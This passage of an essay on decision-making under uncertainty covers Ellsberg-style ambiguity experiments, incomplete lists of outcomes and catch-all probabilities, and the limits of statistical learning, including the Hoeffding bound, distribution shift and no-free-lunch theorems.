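The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this a central criticism of the whole approach in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argued that anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept conduct that most economists think absurd, such as avoiding information. The urn of 90 balls shows why. Suppose you hold a Black or yellow ticket, and a friend who has seen the ball offers to tell you whether it is yellow. After hearing the answer, you may swap your ticket for Red or yellow.

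If the ball is yellow, both tickets win. If it is not, you are choosing between Red and Black. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so you swap under the worst-case rule. If you let your friend speak, you therefore effectively hold a Red or yellow ticket, whose worst expected value is $33.33, instead of a Black or yellow ticket worth $66.67. Under that rule, you should pay up to $33.33 to keep your friend from speaking.

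You could resolve not to swap, whatever you hear. You would keep the $66.67, but you would also hold Black after hearing that the ball is not yellow, even though you would choose Red if offered both tickets afresh. Your choice would then depend on which ticket you held earlier, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared to letting money already spent influence a decision. A defender can reasonably say that it is sensible to keep to the best plan even when part of it looks bad later, but people who use the worst-case rule must still give up either the free use of information or the habit of judging each choice by its future consequences.

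### Soares and the drawers

Nate Soares, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued against the worst-case rule in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014) with a game involving two boxes. You face one of the boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expected gain $3) | Certain gain of $2 |
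| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expected gain $5) | Certain gain of $10 |

Drawer A has a worst expected value of $3 and drawer B has one of $2, so someone who follows the worst-case rule opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000. Soares concluded that the rule makes people pessimistic about one kind of uncertainty but leaves them as willing as anyone else to gamble on every other kind.

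A defender can correctly reply that the rule applies to utilities, so someone who dreads losing $1,000 would give drawer A a much lower value. But Soares used the same point against the rule. He thought that people who want to be cautious should put their caution into the utilities and then maximise expected utility. The game is also a weaker objection to the rule than it looks, since a person who puts the probability of Box 1 above 5/6 and counts only dollars would open drawer A too. But it does show that the worst-case rule ignores Box 2 completely, however likely Box 2 may be.

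Soares's advice about utilities cannot produce the Ellsberg choices, because the only results are $100 and nothing. He must therefore regard those choices as mistakes or as the result of sensible suspicion. Whoever fills the urn may want the bettor to lose, and a bettor who fears this should avoid betting on black, and also avoid betting on red or yellow. Soares accepted this caution when there is evidence of an opponent, but objected to always assuming one.

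His other example concerns a tennis match that has already finished. You know that one player was far better, but not which, so you think your credence that Anabel won ought to be either 0 or 1. Because this allows a credence of 0 for each player, the worst-case rule would have you refuse odds of a billion to one on either of them, which is absurd. Raiffa's coin is one way to avoid this, since a bet on a player chosen by a coin toss has an enormous expected value whoever won. The better answer is that the set of credences was too wide. Knowing that Anabel either won or lost does not mean that the evidence makes both 0 and 1 reasonable credences.

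### What people do with urns

Ellsberg had asked a few experts to reflect. Later experimenters paid ordinary subjects, mostly to find out why so many people avoid unknown odds.

One explanation is that the subjects struggle with two-stage lotteries. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested this at the University of British Columbia with four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer drew a random price for each urn. If it was above the subject's price, the subject sold the bet at the random price, and otherwise kept it. With this procedure, people generally do best to name their true lowest price. The first round had 104 subjects and a $2 prize, and the second had 38 different subjects and a $20 prize.

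| Urn | Mix of balls | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | Nobody tells the subject | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven tickets | A ticket numbered 0 to 10, drawn at random, sets the number of red balls | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| Two tickets | A ticket drawn at random makes the balls all red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

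Three of the four urns, all but the unknown one, give a calculable chance of exactly 1/2. Of the 142 subjects, 23 named the same price for all three, and 22 of those 23 named that price for the unknown urn too. Of the other 119, only six gave the unknown urn the same price as the counted one. In its usual form, the worst-case rule predicts that people will price the three calculable urns alike and the unknown urn lower, but only one subject did so.

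Much of this pattern came from seventeen subjects who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, but Halevy found that it remained strong without them. The others did not all make the same mistake. About half tended to price the counted and two-ticket urns similarly and the eleven-ticket urn differently, while the other half mostly changed their price steadily as the ticket draw had more influence on the outcome.

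Halevy's result weakens the case for taking the Ellsberg choices as evidence for Knight. Many subjects put a lower value on bets whose chances they could have calculated, so missing probabilities were not the only thing they disliked. But later work suggests a looser link between attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage lotteries. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found that most subjects who were neutral about ambiguity still failed to treat a two-stage lottery like the equivalent simple one. Almost a quarter of those who did treat them alike were not neutral about ambiguity. All of these were among the more mathematically trained subjects, so bad arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for their choices. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), whose subjects included policy makers as well as students,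 found a much stronger link between ambiguity and two-stage uncertainty when the chances of the possible mixes were subjective than when they were objective, which is closer to what Knight would have expected.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on the setting. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people avoided vague bets when they judged them beside clear ones, but the effect seemed to disappear when each person judged only one bet. People may dislike feeling ignorant by comparison more than they dislike unknown odds. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in a typical experiment somebody else knows the odds, and avoiding a better-informed opponent is sensible. When that difference in information was removed but the ambiguity remained, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet, the reverse of Ellsberg's finding. Suspicion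 cannot fully explain the aversion Halevy found, since his subjects could choose their own colour and so had little reason to fear a rigged urn.

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point where people become indifferent between Ellsberg's known and unknown bets, and concluded that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. The worst-case rule, in its extreme form, instead predicts strong aversion. If the urn might contain no black balls, a person following the rule should prefer Red to Black even when there is only one red ball.

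The most serious recent challenge, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang's *Is Ellsberg behavior evidence of ambiguity aversion?* (2019), uses Raiffa's idea. In its version of the two-colour experiment, subjects could also choose an option that removes the ambiguity completely and is better than the options Ellsberg's subjects usually chose. Even so, 63% chose an inferior option. The standard theories of ambiguity aversion cannot explain this, because someone who dislikes unknown odds should take the option that eliminates them.

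Economists have also tested a bet in which ambiguity cannot lower the chance of winning. The bettor draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins if the colours match. If a proportion p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1/2 for an evenly mixed urn and higher for any other mix. At p = 0.7, for example, it is 58%. Yet people often choose the counted urn, which is evenly mixed, over the unknown one, and misunderstanding does not fully explain this choice.

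A later experiment by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that subjects did not fully understand the problem, and that explaining it further moved their choices towards what theories of ambiguity aversion predict. This partly supports Ellsberg, who cared about choices that people would stand by after reflection. Together, the experiments show that many people avoid unknown odds, but that their reasons include confusion and comparison with people who know more. The experiments are poor evidence that people have a set of probabilities in mind and look for the worst one.

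### Where the limits of the set come from

Even if few people reason with sets of probabilities, the sets might still be the right way to represent what Knight called uncertainty. A subjectivist will want to assign probabilities to the members of the set as well. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average probability of black is 1/3, so the set reduces to a single number and the bettor has no reason to prefer Red to Black. This is the collapse objection again, now applied to the probabilities of probabilities. People who use a set resist it by refusing to give its members weights.

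A set of probabilities can reflect how much evidence supports an estimate, which a single number does not. Knight's two manufacturers both arrived at 51%, one by guessing and the other after a year of interviews. If they used sets, the one who did the interviews might have a range from 48% to 54% and the other a range from 20% to 80%. This difference can affect what they do even when neither can learn any more. Keynes wanted the weight of evidence to affect choice in this way but could not find a formula for it.

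But someone has to set the limits. For Ellsberg's urn they are well founded, because someone has counted the 30 red balls, which leaves between 0 and 60 black ones. The bettor doesn't know the chance of drawing black, but does know the chance of drawing red and the range in which the chance of black must lie. The copper company has no such count. Under the worst-case rule, it refuses to dig if its lower limit on the chance of expensive copper is 0.2, and digs if the limit is 0.42, since the worst expected result is then a gain of $2 million. If nothing in the evidence favours 0.2 over 0.42, the company has replaced one unfounded number with another. Bewley's rule has the same weakness, because the same lower limit determines whether the company leaves the mine undug.

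A set of probabilities preserves Knight's distinction when the evidence supports limits on a probability but no single number between them. For example, an insurer entering a neighbouring country may know the fire rates in similar countries and reasonably expect the new rate to fall among them. When the evidence doesn't support limits either, anyone using a set has to invent the limits instead of a single probability. A mining company could avoid this by letting the range run from 0 to 1, but the worst-case rule would then lead it to refuse any mine that could lose money, however large the possible gain.

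Even that range does not account for an outcome missing from the list. If Ellsberg's urn contains an unlisted green ball, the calculated worst expected value of a bet on black or yellow is still $66.67, which is too high.

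## Unknown possibilities: when the list of outcomes is incomplete

A bettor who doesn't know the chance of drawing black from Ellsberg's urn still has black on their list of outcomes. Someone who has never thought of a green ball can't price a bet on green or give it a range of probabilities, and their calculations look the same as they would if the list were complete.

The difference matters when people learn from experience. The standard method, Bayes' rule, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis on a list by the probability that the hypothesis gives to what happened (its likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, borrows an example from Feduzi and Runde in which a woman believes that an urn holds only red and black balls and wants to estimate the proportion of red.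 If she starts by treating every proportion as equally likely, then after drawing 12 red balls and 8 black ones she will put the probability of red at 13/22, or 59%. Then she draws a yellow ball. Every mix on her list gives yellow a probability of zero, so rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. She can only write a new list, choose new starting probabilities and begin again, and she would have to do the same if she then drew a blue ball.

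The economist Richard Langlois distinguished uncertainty within a framework from ignorance of the framework itself. In *Subjective Probability and Subjective Economics* (1982), he argued that economists who admired Knight had blurred this distinction by rejecting subjective probability. People can judge the probability of any event they can describe, even one that will happen only once, by comparing it with draws from an urn, but this doesn't help them think of an event that nobody has described.

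### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that his theory needed a list of the possibilities. He introduced the theory with the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
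| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Savage dealt with this doubt by adding it to the list of states, which grows from two to four, and he thought the same solution would always work. It works for any doubt the cook can name, but a cook who has never considered that the bowl might be cracked cannot add that possibility to the list.

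Savage summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life in view of every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not plan even a picnic that way. They have to make most decisions as they arise, by "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that they can follow the proverb within it. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought people rely on judgement and experience.

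Leaving things out of a small world can also distort the probabilities of events on the list. Savage imagined Jones, who is deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a convertible. The car's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm, whether his family falls ill, and what happens to prices, so "convertible" is a less definite result than it looks.

This is like the dollar that is worth less in wartime. Suppose Jones thinks warm and cold summers are equally likely, and the convertible would be worth $1,500 to him in a warm summer and $500 in a cold one. Anyone who lists the prize as just "a convertible" will conclude from his bets that he gives a warm summer a 75% chance, because three quarters of the car's expected value to him comes from warm summers. Savage thought such cases would rarely fool anyone, but he could not find a practical test for them and called this "ground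 for caution".

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives another reason for keeping the world small. In his reading of Savage, people start with hunches rather than probabilities. They ask themselves what they would believe after each possible course of events and adjust the answers until they are consistent. Only then can they work out a single set of starting probabilities, so when they later apply Bayes' rule, they only recover conclusions they have already reached. They cannot do this for an event they could not foresee, so if one happens, they may reasonably change their minds in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Binmore's example is Newton, whom nobody blames for not considering that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up.

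### Futures that do not exist yet

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who published his main works on uncertainty from the 1940s onwards, thought that most important decisions do not fit into a small world. Part of the reason is that people overlook existing facts, but Shackle was more interested in the possibilities that people's own decisions create. When a company launches a new product, its competitors respond and the company responds to them, perhaps with products that nobody had imagined before the launch. Shackle called such decisions "crucial" experiments, which nobody can repeat because they destroy the circumstances that led to them.

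Derbyshire applies this idea to early 2020, when the British government delayed a strict quarantine for two weeks while it modelled the spread of covid. The delay removed the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm, so the later quarantine was a different decision from the one first available. But this is a better example of an irreversible choice than of an unlisted outcome, because a planner could have listed "wait two weeks and lose the chance of containment" in advance. The product launch supports Shackle better, because the company cannot list a rival's invention before anybody has thought of it.

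John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty", the title of their 2020 book, to cover both ambiguity and unknown possibilities. They regard uncertainty as resolvable if people can look up the answer, as with the capital of Pennsylvania, or can use known probabilities, as with roulette. They call all other uncertainty radical, including vague and ill-defined problems and cases where people do not know "the kinds of things that might happen".

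Their best-known example is really neither. The book, which appeared as covid was spreading, warned readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay, writing for SUERF, nevertheless claimed that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. But suppose that a pandemic starts every 30 years on average and that one in a hundred starts in Wuhan. The probability for any given month is then

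1 / (30 × 12 × 100) = 1 in 36,000.

The share for Wuhan is a guess, but the question makes sense. Kay and King also make the more defensible claim that nobody knew enough to attach a probability to such a specific event.

Kay recommends making plans that can survive surprises, by building systems in which one part can fail without bringing down the rest and by keeping more capacity than seems necessary. Before the financial crisis, banks treated spare capital as waste and returned it to shareholders. A reserve is useful when the list of outcomes is incomplete, because it covers a loss whatever the cause. But a bank still has to decide how large the reserve should be, which depends on how often unlisted events happen and how much they cost.

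### Adding "something else" to the list

The usual way to deal with an incomplete list of outcomes is to add a final entry for everything that nobody has thought of, which makes the list complete by definition. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed such a category in reply to an imagined critic who distrusted every risk analysis because of the scenarios missing from it. They accepted that this left open what probability to assign to the category.

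Statisticians had already argued about that question in a debate with Savage published in 1962. In the part quoted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list contains every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. A longer extract in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) includes Dennis Lindley's reply that he would add a brilliant new hypothesis as soon as somebody proposed one, and until then would reserve a probability of ε for everything not on the list. Barnard remarked, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance," and pointed out that this ε could be anything up to 1, although mathematicians normally use the letter for a tiny quantity.

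An example shows why the number matters. An engineer has two theories about a pump that keeps stopping, a worn seal and a faulty sensor. She gives each a probability of 0.45 and reserves 0.10 for something else. She then notices that the pump always stops at three in the morning, a pattern that has a probability of only 0.01 under either theory. If L is the probability of the pattern under "something else", Bayes' rule makes the new probability of the catch-all

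(0.10 × L) / (0.10 × L + 0.90 × 0.01).

| Probability of the pattern under "something else" | New probability of "something else" | New probability of each theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The same observation could make her slightly more confident in her two theories, make no difference, or give her good reason to abandon both, depending on L, the probability of the pattern if the cause is "something else". She has no way to calculate L. She can estimate how a pump with a worn seal behaves, but "something else" includes a timer on the power supply, which would make the pattern almost certain, and a corroded pipe, which would not. To average over such causes, she would have to list them and give each a probability, and if she could do that, she would not need the catch-all. She could avoid the catch-all only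 by starting with a complete list, such as every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

A low likelihood counts against a theory only if some alternative gives a higher one, so 0.01 is not enough by itself to discredit both theories. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million if the coin is fair, yet nobody takes the sequence as proof that the coin is unfair. The engineer finds three in the morning suspicious because she can vaguely imagine a cause that involves a clock.

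The catch-all does less harm when she only has to compare the theories on her list. If another observation is twice as likely with a worn seal as with a faulty sensor, the odds between the two become 2 to 1 whatever L is, which was Lindley's point. She can then decide which part to replace first, but not whether to replace either part or call an electrician.

Shackle thought it an "insidious fallacy" that adding a catch-all for unlisted outcomes could solve the problem while people still measured uncertainty with probabilities. When a new possibility emerges, its probability has to come from the catch-all or, if that is too small, from the outcomes already listed. Derbyshire adds that people tend to make the catch-all too small. For example, they give a lower probability of being late tomorrow than they get by adding up their chances of oversleeping, meeting traffic and stopping to talk to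 someone.

Shackle's alternative was to ask how surprised a person would be by each outcome, for example on a scale from 0 for no surprise to 10 for astonishment. These numbers do not have to add up to a fixed total. A company might give 0 to a competitor's price cut, 2 to customers ignoring its product and 7 to a ban. If it then thinks of a strike and gives it 3, the other numbers stay the same. Shackle's decision maker chooses by comparing the most striking good and bad outcomes of each option.

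This removes the bookkeeping problem, and Derbyshire may be right that it encourages people to imagine more scenarios. But Shackle's scale has no link to anything outside the person's mind, so nobody can check a 3 against experience. A bank cannot use such numbers to set a reserve, because it has no way to combine them across thousands of loans. Giving "something else" a 0 only records that the bank would not be surprised by an outcome it had not listed.

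### Estimating how much is unseen

The probability of the catch-all can sometimes be estimated from data. Suppose a factory has records of 100 machine failures, 12 of which were of types that occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/100, or 12%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

We can see why this works by removing each failure from the records in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 99. It does for all but the 12 failures whose type occurred only once. If all the failures come independently from the same unchanging source, the removed failure is related to the other 99 much as the next failure is related to the 100 on record. The next failure should therefore have about a 12% chance of being a new type. With so few records, that figure could easily be wrong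 by four or five percentage points.

The factory now has a well-founded probability for types of failure that nobody there has seen, and it can expect about one new type in its next ten failures. In Knight's terms, these new types form a group with a measurable frequency. At least for events that happen often, the result also refutes the claim that nobody can know what probability a catch-all should have.

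We cannot tell from the estimate what the new failures will be. The engineer investigating the pump could now reserve 0.12 for "something else" instead of 0.10, but the probability of "something else" after the three o'clock pattern would still depend on L, from 0.12 if L is 0.01 to 0.87 if L is 0.5.

It doesn't reveal the cost either. If familiar failures cost $10,000 on average and new ones cost the same, the expected cost of the next failure is $10,000. If new ones cost $1 million, it is

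(0.88 × $10,000) + (0.12 × $1,000,000) = $128,800.

If the factory assumes that new types of failure will cost about as much as the 12 that occurred once, it could underestimate the expected cost of a failure. A catastrophic type that accounts for one failure in a thousand has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 records. If it costs $50 million, it adds $50,000 to the expected cost of every failure.

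The 12% also depends on how the engineers sort the failures. If they sort them by the exact part that broke, perhaps 60 will each be the only one of their type, and the estimate rises to 60%. If they sort them only into electrical and mechanical failures, no type will have just one failure, and the estimate falls to zero. Each estimate is correct for its own list of types, so someone has to decide which differences matter. If the factory replaces its machines next year, the old records may be a poor guide to how often the new ones will fail in unfamiliar ways. No such records exist for a European war or the first launch of a new product.

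### When a new outcome turns up

When people discover a new outcome, they have to fit it into their existing beliefs. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this. They start from a person's choices, as Savage did, but allow the list of outcomes to grow. Their rule keeps the odds between the old outcomes the same.

Suppose that a doctor gives a feverish patient a 0.6 probability of having flu and 0.4 of having malaria, and then reads about a newly identified disease with the same symptoms. If the doctor gives the new disease a probability of 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion:

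flu 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, malaria 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The odds of flu to malaria are still 3 to 2 after the person learns of a third disease. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs an ordinary Bayesian update backwards. If a test later rules out the new disease, the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is a sensible default, since learning that a third disease exists is no reason to change the odds between the other two. Karni and Vierø also assume that the person's attitude to risk stays the same, so the old choices still help to predict the new ones.

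The doctor still has to choose the 0.2, because the rule also permits other values, such as 0.5. That choice would lower the probability of flu to 0.30 and of malaria to 0.20.

It can also be hard to say what counts as an old outcome. Suppose half the patients doctors had recorded as having malaria turn out to have had the new disease. The sensible probabilities are then 0.6 for flu, 0.2 for malaria and 0.2 for the new disease, which changes the odds between flu and malaria from 3:2 to 3:1. A defender of the rule can reply that the old entry was really "whatever doctors have been calling malaria", which keeps its probability of 0.4 and now has two parts. That saves the rule, but the doctor must first decide whether the discovery splits an old entry or adds a new one, and the rule does not cover that decision.

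Binmore more cautiously suggests keeping the old probabilities and using a range for the new distinctions. If the new disease falls within the old malaria entry, its probability lies between 0 and 0.4, because the old probabilities do not determine how to divide that entry. This range accurately reflects what the doctor knows, but it is very wide.

A later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxes the rule by letting a discovery eliminate states that the person had thought possible. Another, by Karni and Vierø (2016), extends it to include people's expectation that they will discover something unimaginable, with a probability for the discovery and a value for its unknown consequences. The probability and the value both come from the person's choices. A bank's large reserve may show that it expects surprises, but not that it expects the right number of them.

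Scientists face the same problem when somebody proposes a new theory. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed an "open-minded" form of Bayesian reasoning that can add new hypotheses as they are proposed. Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that a person's predictions will eventually agree with the true hypothesis if it is on the list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that the open-minded form loses this guarantee, and offers a revised form that keeps a version of it. That version still applies only in the long run, and only once somebody has thought of the true hypothesis.

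### Rough probabilities for broad categories

One strong reply from defenders of probability is that people rarely need a complete list of outcomes. An insurer with 300 fires a year among 100,000 houses does not have to know every way a house can catch fire. The 300 already include strange cases, and if five of next year's fires start in ways nobody has ever seen, the premiums will probably still cover them. The category "house fire" includes unknown causes, and the insurer knows how often house fires happen and what they cost.

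The same approach can work without good statistics. Kay and King's warning about a virus that did not yet exist was a forecast about a broad category, and a hospital that believed the warning could have stored masks without knowing anything about the virus. The Lloyd's underwriters in Knight's survey priced insurance on coronations and against rain at fêtes by little more than guesswork, and their premiums covered the losses.

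Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people cannot control which possibilities they are unaware of, but do seem to learn which situations are more likely to surprise them. For example, a builder renovating an old house expects more unforeseen problems than when building the twentieth identical bungalow, and sets aside more money for them.

Savage's son Sam makes a related argument against Kay and King in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He agrees that people cannot model a whole economy as they would a game of dice, but objects to replacing calculation with stories. He compares small worlds to arithmetic and large ones to accounting. Accountants have to watch for fraud, which arithmetic does not reveal, but they still need to know that 1 + 1 = 2. He admires William Perry, a former US defense secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, who said that he had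 never built a mathematical model to solve a problem at the Pentagon, because there was never enough time or data, but that his training made him think differently. Perry's experience supports learning probability, but it is hardly evidence that numbers were available for his decisions.

The insurer's method is sound because unknown causes of fire lead to a known kind of loss, at a rate that has been steady. It fails if a new cause changes that rate, as when wildfires reach a town that has never had one. The builder relies on experience with earlier old houses to set the allowance and to judge which jobs will bring surprises. If people underestimate the probability of a broad category, as in the example of being late, they can improve their estimate by listing the specific possibilities, adding up their probabilities and leaving some probability for those they missed. A company launching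 a product unlike anything on the market can do this too, but it has no earlier launches to help it judge how much to leave. One sensible manager might set aside 5% of the budget for surprises and another 50%, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

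## What statistical learning assumes about the future

A company launching an unfamiliar product has no earlier launches to learn from, but a hospital that admits thousands of patients a year has plenty of examples, so it can use statistical learning. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts whether a newly admitted patient will need intensive care within a week. It tests the model on 738 past patients whose records were not used to build it, and 74 of the predictions are wrong, an error rate of 10%.

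In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such a measurement is likely to be from the truth. If n test cases come independently from one source, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of five percentage points, ε is 0.05 and the formula becomes 2e^(−0.005n). This falls to 0.05 when n reaches ln 40 / 0.005, or about 738. With that many patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's true error rate lies between 5% and 15%. A margin of one point would take 25 times as many patients, about 18,400.

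Hoeffding's bound holds for any model and any source, so the hospital doesn't need to know why patients get worse or how many of them do. In Knight's terms, it has put the model's mistakes into a group with a measurable frequency.

The hospital must settle on the model before it looks at the results, though. If it tries 1,000 models on the same patients and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the winner probably owes some of its score to luck. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a version of the bound that allows for this. Each model gets a share P of the total probability in advance, and the margin in one direction is

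√((ln 1/P + ln 1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 equal shares and a δ of 0.025 in each direction, a five-point margin takes 2,120 patients instead of 738.

A model's errors on the examples it learned from are a much poorer guide to its errors on new ones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault and other firms, applies a standard bound to a neural network with a complexity of 100,000, roughly its number of adjustable parameters. The bound requires about 10^15 training examples to bring the two error rates within 0.001 of a percentage point of each other.

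### When later patients are different

Hoeffding's bound applies only to patients from the same source as the test cases. Suppose that the model's error rate for them really is 10%, and that a fifth of later patients come from a source the hospital never tested, such as travellers with a new disease. The model could be wrong about every one of these, so its overall error rate could reach

(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 100%) = 28%.

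It could also be right about all of them, which would bring the rate down to 8%. The hospital cannot tell from the 738 records which of these figures is correct, and testing another million patients from the old source would not help.

Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for such a change in the source of the data. The mildest kind changes only the mix of patients. If more of them are old, but old patients fare as they did before, the hospital can give its results for old patients more weight. A new drug harms the predictions more because it changes outcomes for patients whose records look the same as before. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) notes that learners that adapt to a new source have information that a shift has occurred and usually have enough cases from that source.

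Even without new cases, the hospital can bound its error rate if it has a limit on how much the source of cases will change. One measure of the distance between two sources is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If that distance is at most 0.2, the error rate can rise by at most 20 points, to 30%. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a set of possible sources and separates the distance due to differences among the cases from the distance due to people labelling the same case differently. But the hospital can't learn from old records how different a future source will be, so someone has to supply the limit of 0.2.

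Even without a shift, people may disagree about the reference class. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients, and it errs on 5% of the 800 under 70 and 30% of the 200 who are older. The overall error rate is 10%, but 30% seems more relevant to a patient of 75. The margin for 200 patients is nearly ten points, and if only 20 of them also have diabetes, the margin for that group is 30 points. A bigger test narrows these margins, but it doesn't settle which group's error rate to use for a particular patient.

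Delseny and colleagues show that the acceptable error rate also depends on where people use the model. A system that misses one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour in a city where it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour on a country road where it meets one an hour.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care. Doctors watch these patients closely and treat them early, and only ten get worse. The model may have been right about what would have happened without the warning, but the new records make it look badly wrong. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will learn that such patients are at much lower risk, and doctors who trust it may no longer treat them early.

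Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose a radio station forecasts that a share f of a town will go to the beach, and some people avoid crowds, so the actual share is 0.9 − 0.8f. A forecast of 50% comes true, and every other forecast is wrong. But the station can find the right figure only if it knows how people react. If everyone avoids a road that it describes as jammed and drives to one that it describes as clear, neither description can come true. A forecast of war can also change the outcome, since it may lead a government to arm or to negotiate.

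### No free lunch

So far we have assumed that the hospital already had a model. It also needs a method for building one from examples, ideally one that works whatever the source of the examples. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that no method has a general advantage on cases it has not seen. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, each does better than the other in equally many possible situations. This result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, holds even if one method tests several models on spare data and keeps the best, while the other keeps the worst.

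In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with a person who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Two rules start by predicting tasty oatmeal on the first day. After that, one predicts that each day's oatmeal will be like the previous day's, and the other predicts the opposite.

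| What the oatmeal was like | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good, good | 0 | 2 |
| Good, good, bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good, bad, good | 2 | 0 |
| Good, bad, bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, good, good | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, good, bad | 3 | 1 |
| Bad, bad, good | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, bad, bad | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, as many as a person would expect to make by tossing a coin. Each rule gets every prediction right in one history, gets every prediction wrong in another, makes one mistake in each of three others, and makes two in each of the remaining three.

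Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, so most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the numbers wrapping round after 18 like hours on a clock, also fits all three examples and turns 0 into 9. Among all the rules that fit, the same number give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. A preference for small families of rules does not decide between these two, since both belong to families with 361 members.

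This is compatible with Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far a model's measured error rate is likely to be from its true one but does not guarantee that anyone can build a good model. If every way of labelling patients were equally likely, the hospital's test would almost certainly show an error rate near 50%, and the bound would still hold for that figure.

The usual reply to Wolpert is that the world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Giving equal weight to every history made past draws useless in Keynes's urn of four balls, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues support the reply with data. At most one in 512 random bit strings has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string, but they could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also found that neural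 networks designed for images could learn from tables of advertising clicks and airline delays, and that language models favoured simple sequences even before training.

Wolpert answered that anyone who relies on a method still has to show that it suits the real world, because other unequal weights would favour other methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify equal weights too. They are right that he did not show that all methods are equally good. But their criticism does not affect the weaker theorem that every method that works only from data fails in some situation where another would succeed, because that theorem uses no weights.

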